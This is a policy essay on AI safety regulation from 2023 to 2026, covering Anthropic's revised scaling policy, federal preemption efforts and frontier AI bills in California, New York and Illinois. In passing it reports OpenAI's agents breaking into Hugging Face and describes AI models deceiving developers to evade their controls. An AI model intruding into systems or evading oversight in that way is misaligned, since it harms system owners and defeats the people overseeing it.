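Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It listed dangerous abilities that future models might have and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund quote the company's description of an earlier version as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

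Anthropic gave up that promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes the stricter safeguards, but as recommendations for the whole industry, and adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

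Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they didn't. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies could be finished. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but it found that they had become more interested in competitiveness. Some of the safeguards it might eventually need were beyond any one company. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

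Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. If Anthropic had admitted that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have had to adopt expensive safeguards or pause, so the company had a reason to avoid doing so.

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It also began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models. But whether it will delay a model now depends mostly on its competitors:

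| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every competitor at the frontier has strong safeguards | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
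| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The first two apply only to models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large teams of top researchers.

#### How much changed

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The next major version, in October 2024, also let it do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

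Williams and Freund still see a loss. Anthropic used to start from a high standard and would have had to justify lowering it, but now it starts from a lower one and will raise it only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. A pause would also have been a believable warning because it is costly. A report that the risk is too high is unlikely to have the same effect when the company is releasing the model anyway. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise but not the reports.

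Anthropic's explanation supports part of the argument from self-interest. A shared rule helps when a company won't take a precaution alone but says it would if its rivals did too. In its new policy, Anthropic suggests that outside bodies should probably decide whether each frontier developer has made its case for safety. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

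An American law might not be enough to meet the conditions of Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, which requires strong evidence about every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model. If one of them were Chinese, a law that bound only American companies wouldn't provide that evidence. Williams and Freund also pointed out that if the problem is collective action, as Anthropic argues, the company should be pressing for strong regulation, and they thought its efforts fell short.

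### The ten-year moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws was making it harder for American companies to compete with China, according to Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025). Altman told Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the measure was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta.

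Supporters of the moratorium argued both that having fifty state rulebooks was a problem and that rules slow American companies down. A single national rulebook, even a strict one, would solve the first problem but not the second. The moratorium included no national safety rules to replace the state ones, so it addressed the second complaint. The test set out earlier was whether a company wants national duties to start before state duties end. By that test, lobbying for the moratorium is evidence against the claim that developers want safety rules.

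The China argument failed in the Senate. Republicans first weakened the moratorium by making it a condition of receiving federal money for broadband or AI infrastructure. Cruz then tried to save it by cutting it to five years and exempting some laws on child safety and on imitations of performers' voices. Most Republican governors objected to the moratorium, as did parents whose children had died after harm online. One of those parents, Megan Garcia, who was suing Character.AI, wrote that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and Cruz voted with the majority. He blamed its defeat on several opponents, including China.

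The vote suggests that political backlash can outweigh rivalry when the harm has known victims. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risks, because senators mostly defended state laws on children, deepfakes and consumer protection.

### The order of December 2025

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In his order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that to win a "race with adversaries", American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order doesn't name China, but Trump said at the signing that there would be only one winner, probably "the U.S. or China", according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

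Besides creating the Justice Department task force, the order told:

- the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws, and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them
- other agencies to consider making grants conditional on a state not passing or enforcing such laws
- the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state ones
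- White House advisers to draft a law that would preempt state AI laws, except those on subjects such as child safety and states' own use of AI

The exception for children follows the same pattern as the Senate vote. The government was willing to leave in place rules that protect the most sympathetic victims, but promised a "minimally burdensome" standard for everything else.

The order had less legal force than its language suggests. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that Congress displaced state rules on airlines and car emissions by passing laws, whereas the Justice Department's task force has to win in court. In April 2026, Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law that would require developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used in decisions such as hiring and health care. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks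 later, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026).

Musk had cautiously supported SB 1047, which doesn't necessarily contradict xAI's opposition to Colorado's law. SB 1047 was about catastrophes, while xAI argued that Colorado's law would force it to change what its chatbot Grok says.

#### A signing that Trump called off

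Trump also cited competition with China in objecting to a much milder federal measure, an order that included voluntary government testing of powerful models up to 90 days before their release. He was due to sign it on 21 May 2026 but cancelled the signing hours beforehand, saying "We're leading China" and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". On 2 June he signed a version that cut the 90 days to 30 (Sheehan 2026, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*).

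The tests would have been voluntary, so a developer that expected to fall behind could have refused. The argument about rivalry with China still delayed the order and shortened the testing period, but it didn't stop the order. New models' hacking abilities, particularly those of Anthropic's Mythos, had given the government a security reason to want testing.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

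A government that buys AI can also press a developer to loosen its restrictions. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human making the decision. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

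Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced he would apply the supply-chain label. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the military's classified networks. It said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

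Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same week as Hegseth's deadline. It gave up that precaution because of commercial rivalry, but accepted a serious commercial loss to keep two others. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up money for its principles. It is weaker evidence of self-interest in safety, because Anthropic might have earned more by agreeing. A rival took the work at once, which also shows that one company's refusal may achieve little without a rule that binds the others.

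#### When government work removes liability

Working for the government can also reduce what a developer has to pay after an accident. The main precedent is *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. The Court ruled that a company isn't liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

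1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The company warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The Court reasoned that the government has to weigh safety against military performance. If contractors had to pay for the government's choices, they would refuse the work or raise their prices.

An AI developer would struggle to use this defence for an ordinary model. The Court gave the example of an official who orders standard helicopters by model number. If the helicopters have a bad hatch, the maker gets no protection, because the government never chose that feature. A military customer that buys the same Claude or ChatGPT as everyone else is in much the same position. Precise specifications for a model's behaviour would also be hard to write, because that behaviour emerges from training.

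The defence becomes more plausible if the government asks for a particular change. Suppose the department orders a version without a safeguard, the developer warns of the danger, and the department approves the change in detail. If someone then dies because the safeguard is missing, the developer is much more likely to avoid liability than if it had removed the safeguard on its own. The third condition gives developers a reason to disclose the dangers they know about, but not to look for others.

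The Defense Production Act could offer further protection, because it shields companies from liability for what they do to comply with an order under it. How far that shield covers claims by injured third parties is unsettled. A developer in Anthropic's position that gave in to a customer's demand to drop a safeguard could therefore keep the customer and avoid much of its legal risk.

### Would safety rules lose the race?

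Trump's order and the moratorium were both based on the belief that rules would make the United States lose its lead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri rejects the three assumptions it depends on: that the lead from deregulation would last, that safety rules slow innovation, and that racing ahead makes a country more secure.

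#### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri argues that AI abilities spread too quickly for a lead to be worth much. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A country that gave up safety rules to get ahead would soon lose the advantage and still lack the rules.

But a short lead is also easier to lose. A three-month delay would erase an eighth of a two-year American lead, but half of a six-month one. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, warn that other countries would use any new limits on American AI to catch up or pull ahead. Gaps can also widen. Sheehan notes that American companies regained some of their advantage in the year to June 2026, helped by having more money and computing power.

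The disagreement is about how much a lead of a few months matters. For most products, it matters to the companies but hardly at all to national security. It could matter a great deal if one country had an AI that found flaws in the other's military software, or an AI that rapidly improved itself. Abiri thinks racing is most dangerous in the case of self-improving AI, because the winner might deploy a system it can't control.

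#### Whether rules slow innovation

On innovation, Abiri points to companies that say clear rules help them develop products, and to environmental standards that helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. He also cites a review of research on environmental rules, which found that the rules generally had small effects on competitiveness.

The comparison has a weakness, because a duty to test for dangerous abilities doesn't create a new market the way limits on exhaust fumes did for electric cars, though it may reassure cautious buyers. Several AI companies withheld models from Europe because of its digital rules, which supports McBride and Thierer more directly.

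#### Whether racing brings security

Finally, Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country less secure by helping its enemies spread false information, carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons. McBride and Thierer replied in January 2025 that recent research made new biological and chemical threats from AI look unlikely. A year later, Anthropic had difficulty showing that its models posed little biological risk, which makes their reply much less convincing.

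They argue more convincingly that authoritarian governments would sign safety agreements and then break them. But a domestic rule doesn't depend on China keeping a promise. A testing rule that stops an American model from helping an American terrorist does some good even if China ignores the danger.

#### What safety work costs in time

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of the safety rules under discussion in late 2025. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. He assumed a large developer would spend $25 million on similar work, and expected the next generation of models to cost $25 billion or more to train. Testing would then add about 0.1% to the cost of training.

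People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% instead. He added another 1% for likely future requirements, such as outside audits and tracking where chips are. With costs 2% higher, an American model that would have been 10 times the size of China's best would be about 9.8 times as large.

His figures also give a rough estimate in days. He equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If each equal percentage increase in computing power is worth the same amount of time, the loss from a 2% increase in costs is:

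(log 1.02 ÷ log 10) × 1 to 2 years = about 3 to 6 days

The same method allows a comparison with other policies:

| Change | Approximate loss of American lead |
|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules add 10% | 15 to 30 days |
| A 30-day wait that halts all progress | 30 days |
| A 90-day wait that halts all progress | 90 days |
| Chip sales to China cut the computing advantage from 10 times to 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

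Delay is the main weakness in Alexander's case. His informants included it in their 1% figure, but if a developer did nothing during a mandatory 90-day wait, it would lose at least 15 times as much time as it would from the 2% increase. The developer would probably keep working, since it could use the finished model internally and start training the next one. The country would therefore lose far less time than the company's customers would.

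Alexander also accepts that some laws could do much more damage. He thinks rules like Colorado's could slow AI adoption, the part of the race where he considers China strongest, because they affect every school, hospital and small business that uses AI for decisions. Rules for a few frontier developers wouldn't slow adoption, and they might even help the United States, for example by requiring developers to protect their models from Chinese spies.

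He bases his sharpest criticism on the bottom row of the table. Some prominent opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, then a White House adviser, supported selling more chips to China. If they cared most about the US lead, he argues, chip sales should have worried them far more than safety tests.

#### What happened after China regulated

Sheehan's evidence is China's record since its rules on generative AI took effect in 2023. At that time, China's best models were far behind American ones, and some developers, faced with the required tests, gave up on generative AI and moved into industrial uses. Yet by early 2025 DeepSeek was competing with American developers and had cut the value of American technology shares by hundreds of billions of dollars.

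Sheehan doesn't think the rules caused this success. He gives more credit to China's researchers and large technology companies, and believes regulation matters much less than talent, money and computing power. He also credits the way China regulated, with narrow rules that officials revised often and technical standards that companies helped write. Regulators who had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022 learned from years of meetings with developers, and enforcement became quicker and more reasonable.

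China's experience shows that a country can regulate AI heavily and still compete, but not how fast Chinese companies would have grown without the rules. The rules also did little to slow frontier research, since they dealt mainly with what chatbots told the public and exempted models that a company hadn't released to the public in China. An American law that stopped a developer from training a dangerous model would be a different kind of burden, and China's experience doesn't show how it would affect competition.

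On this evidence, disclosure and testing rules for frontier developers would probably shorten the United States' lead over China by days or weeks, not end it. A long compulsory halt could shorten it much more, and how much that mattered would depend on how close China was.

### Safety in parallel

If domestic rules impose little burden, each government could adopt them without waiting for the other. Sheehan calls his version of this idea "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer because an accident would threaten its own security, and the two would exchange information that helps both do this better. He doubts that they can currently agree on meaningful binding limits.

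The most useful information to share would be about testing, such as how to check whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade human control. Some of this is risky to share, because a method for detecting an ability may help someone build it. Sheehan would weigh how much each technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. One that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. The United States has more experience with technical safety research, and China has more with running a registration and testing system.

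Neither side would have to trust the other. Sheehan expects that officials could tell from a long technical conversation whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a danger. Without contact, each government will tend to assume that the other is ignoring safety, which strengthens the case at home for doing the same. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. Sheehan warns against using it to trade Chinese safety measures for American chips, because a government that regulates only as a concession won't do it well. He accepts that the approach may prove too modest.

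#### Where a state and its developers disagree

Sheehan's argument depends on the interests of states, which can be stronger than those of developers. A government has to deal with a catastrophe even if the company that caused it is bankrupt. It also has reason to stop any company from building a system nobody can control, since it could threaten the government's power. A 90-day test before release may cost a developer a large share of a new model's early sales, while the state loses little if its agencies can use the model during the test.

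A state can also want less caution than a developer does. The Defense Department, for example, wanted to use Claude in ways that Anthropic refused to allow. Governments want AI for weapons and intelligence, and to get it they may accept risks that a company with a reputation to protect would not. In China, the state wanted to control information, so it imposed strict rules on developers about political content years before officials paid much attention to the risk of losing control of AI.

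National self-interest therefore leads to safety rules only when leaders believe the danger at home is greater than the danger of falling behind. Trump's decisions in May and June 2026 show that this judgment can change quickly.

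## State and federal bills, and what each company asked for (2025 to August 2026)

While Trump's position on testing shifted, three states passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and members of Congress drafted a national one. Developers took positions on most of these bills. Those positions are more informative than general calls for regulation, because each bill would have changed what the companies had to do or might have to pay.

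### California's second attempt

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Senator Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts most of its duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. To meet this definition, the incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

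These large developers must:

- publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model
- regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from using their models inside the company
- report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger
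- let employees who work on these risks raise concerns anonymously, and not punish those who report a danger

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the penalty. The law also preserves existing rights to sue, so a victim can still bring a negligence claim.

Under SB 53, each developer writes its own safety framework rather than meeting a standard set by the law. It can weaken that framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore limit its obligations by promising little, and the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, which it did in February 2026.

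#### What legislators took out

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists more than a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators removed independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. They also removed protections for contractors who report dangers, which matters because developers often hire outsiders to test their models.

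Another change narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it under that category only if someone dies or is injured. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, the developer has to report this only if the episode shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. So it is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

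### What the companies wanted from SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. It warned that without such a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and said the bill would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". This is almost exactly the argument that safety measures put a company at less of a disadvantage when its competitors must adopt them too.

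Anthropic had little to lose from the bill, which would "formalize practices" that it and many rivals already followed. But it asked for additions, including more detail about developers' tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. Its proposed improvements didn't include audits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED he liked the bill's distinction between large and small companies because "we don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition".

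In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state law if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and had already agreed to let the federal government test its models, so the proposal would have added almost nothing to its commitments.

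The European code has real requirements, which Lehane described as similar to those California was considering. A federal agreement could be much looser, since the developer negotiates its terms. The final law adopted only a small part of the idea, letting state officials accept compliance with a federal rule on reporting incidents if that rule is at least about as strict as California's.

Lehane also argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules burdened their American competitors. That is a reasonable objection to fifty different sets of state rules, but a weaker one to SB 53, the first state law of its kind. OpenAI (2025) warned in a post about the letter that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety".

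Other companies were also less supportive of the bill than Anthropic. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Meta, like OpenAI, saw positive aspects in it but didn't explicitly endorse it, and Andreessen Horowitz objected to it.

Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless legislators changed it. They wanted 60 days to fix violations before any fine, and called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also objected to the revenue threshold because a small company could build a dangerous model, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Lehane had asked for the opposite, an exemption for small developers. The groups' objection has merit on safety grounds, but meeting it would also have extended the bill to start-ups, which could have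 raised their costs or turned them against the bill.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators had passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, earlier in 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have.

Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing the bill's text with California's almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the original in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She also wanted the two states to share "a unified benchmark",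 according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

In both states the main changes went in the same direction:

| Version | Who had the main duties | Outside audit | Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 before the September 2025 amendments | Frontier developers with over $100 million in revenue | From 2030 | No | $10 million |
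| SB 53 as signed | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | No | No | $1 million |
| RAISE as first passed | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Every year | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations |
| RAISE as amended | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

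The sponsors kept some provisions that California's law lacked. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe one has happened. A new state office can write further rules and charge large developers for its running costs. But Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendments removed special protection for whistleblowers, which California's law has. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

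Under the revenue threshold, a start-up could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on a frontier model, earn very little, and escape most of the duties. Such a company might also be unable to pay damages if it were sued. Route Fifty reports that the original test would have covered more companies from countries such as China, because those companies tend to have lower revenue. The weaker rule therefore exempted more Chinese developers, although opponents of state rules often warn that stronger rules favour them.

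Industry influence on New York's RAISE Act is clearer than the position of any one developer. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, accused technology and venture capital companies of trying to "literally write their own AI safety laws". Groups that had held fundraisers for Governor Hochul also pushed for a weaker text, according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. This lobbying doesn't prove that Hochul changed the bill for donors, since she could also have wanted to match California for its own sake.

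### Illinois and the liability shield

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly took opposite sides on SB 3444, an Illinois bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. The bill proposed a liability shield, which would free a company from liability if the company met stated conditions.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing power. The shield covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

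A developer would not be liable for such harm if it:

1. had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly
2. had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model
3. had published a report on the model's risks when it released the model

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. OpenAI had asked California to recognise the same two routes six months earlier. The resemblance suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI influenced the bill.

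The shield would have removed ordinary negligence claims for the worst accidents. Suppose a developer publishes its documents and follows its protocol but carelessly overlooks a danger, and its model then acts on its own and seriously injures people. With 99 victims and an invented award of $5 million each, the developer would owe $495 million, but with 100 victims the shield would apply and it would owe nothing.

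#### The case for and against the shield

OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. One could add that the bill would have introduced safety disclosures Illinois didn't yet require, and that the threat of liability was already limited because few developers could pay for the damage from a huge disaster.

Unlike the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power, SB 3444 did not require developers to carry insurance for victims or provide government cover. A developer that published nothing would have lost its liability shield, but officials could not have fined it.

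The law professor Anat Lior said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that the bill set "the bar very low", because companies engaged in very dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind. Weil, who had proposed punitive damages for near-catastrophes, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The company instead supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, set up incident reporting, and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

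Anthropic's opposition to the bill is strong evidence because the liability shield would have protected Anthropic too, a benefit that could one day have been worth billions of dollars. But the company gave up less than it seems, since experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic also bars children from its chatbot, so liability for harm to children would have threatened it less than it threatened OpenAI.

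SB 3444 had made little progress by early April, when the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) still listed its latest action as referral to a Senate committee on 18 February.

#### The law that Illinois passed

The frontier safety law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 was a different bill, SB 315. Like the California and New York laws, it requires published frameworks and incident reports. It also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which both of those states had dropped (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits check whether a developer meets its own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), so a developer with weak standards could still pass. The law takes effect in January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

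WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. TechNet complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national framework. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

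OpenAI thus backed both protection from lawsuits and a law requiring audits in the same legislative session. These positions are consistent if OpenAI wanted predictable costs, because a developer can budget for a yearly audit but not for a lawsuit over a hundred deaths.

### Bills in Congress and requests from the White House

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, including state law on developers' liability. Americans mostly sue for injuries under state law, so a federal law that removed those claims without replacing them could have protected developers more broadly than SB 3444, which covered only the largest disasters. Trump's order of 2 June required much less of developers than the states did, because it left testing before release voluntary.

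Two days later, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It offered companies relief from some state laws in return for binding national duties. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its main terms:

- Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would publish safety frameworks and disclose a model's risks before releasing it.
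- Licensed independent auditors, with full access to a company's records, staff and systems, would check compliance every six months.
- Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that already tests models with developers' consent, would oversee the system and receive $300 million over three years.
- States could not regulate how companies develop AI models for three years, but could still regulate how people use them.

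These duties would be considerably stricter than California's. A violation that lasted 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under California's law. The national duties and the limits on states would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Safety groups still objected to the draft's preemption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said the draft turned the minimum set by states into "a federal ceiling". Trahan's office replied that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the national standards. But a state that discovered a new danger in how companies train models would have to wait for Congress to act.

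The draft was then split into 11 bills so that several committees could work on them at once. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which would require developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, though Obernolte hoped for a vote in December.

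Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits. But a developer could support those measures and still oppose the draft's daily fines.

### OpenAI asks California for more

On 21 August 2026, about a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to make developers watch for dangerous behaviour, such as breaking into computer systems, while they train and test a model, and to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

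These measures are burdensome. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI's new safeguards required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, said the proposal could create a regulatory "moat" against smaller developers, but he thought the protections might also be necessary.

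Applying the new duties only to developers above SB 53's revenue threshold would answer part of this objection. OpenAI would gain mainly over its large rivals. Once it has decided to pay for these safeguards, a law requiring them would add little to its costs but would force any rival without them to accept similar costs and delays. OpenAI would gain whether it mainly wanted to prevent another break-in or to avoid falling behind.

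OpenAI still favored uniform rules. It wanted states to pass "compatible" laws that could become the basis of a national framework, according to *OpenAI's Push on Regulation* (Willing, 2026). A week later it endorsed another California bill, on chatbots and children. In a letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), OpenAI said the bill built on measures it had long supported.

### Money for elections

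Companies and their leaders also gave money to political groups on both sides. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state rules and says it wants a single national framework, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

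On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Carson, who criticised the House draft, helps lead the group.

Leading the Future's total for 2025 was more than six times Anthropic's gift, so most of this money favoured lighter rules. Brockman's donation also makes OpenAI's position less clear, because the company supported SB 315 while its president funded a group trying to defeat one of the politicians best known for writing such laws.

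### Safety, uniformity or protection from lawsuits

| Company or group | Bill | Position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SB 53 (California) | Supported | Competition might otherwise push developers to cut safety work |
| OpenAI | SB 53, in 2025 | Wanted European or federal commitments to count as compliance | Avoid duplicate rules and stay ahead of China |
| OpenAI | SB 53, in August 2026 | Asked for stricter duties | Raise safety and security across the industry |
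| TechNet and two other business groups | SB 53 | Opposed unless amended | Cover risky models whatever the developer's size; fines too high |
| OpenAI | SB 3444 (Illinois) | Supported | Reduce serious risks while keeping AI available |
| Anthropic | SB 3444 | Opposed | Developers should be accountable for harm |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | SB 315 (Illinois) | Supported | OpenAI hoped state laws would shape a national one |
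| TechNet | SB 315 | Objected to the audits | No national standards for auditors to apply |
| OpenAI | SB 1119 (California) | Supported | Builds on its existing protections for children |

If developers simply wanted safety, we would expect them to have fought to keep the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Anthropic comes closest to acting this way because it opposed a shield that would have protected it and spent $20 million on candidates who favour regulation. Yet it praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It might also gain commercially from rules that suit a company known for caution, which would be consistent with the argument from self-interest.

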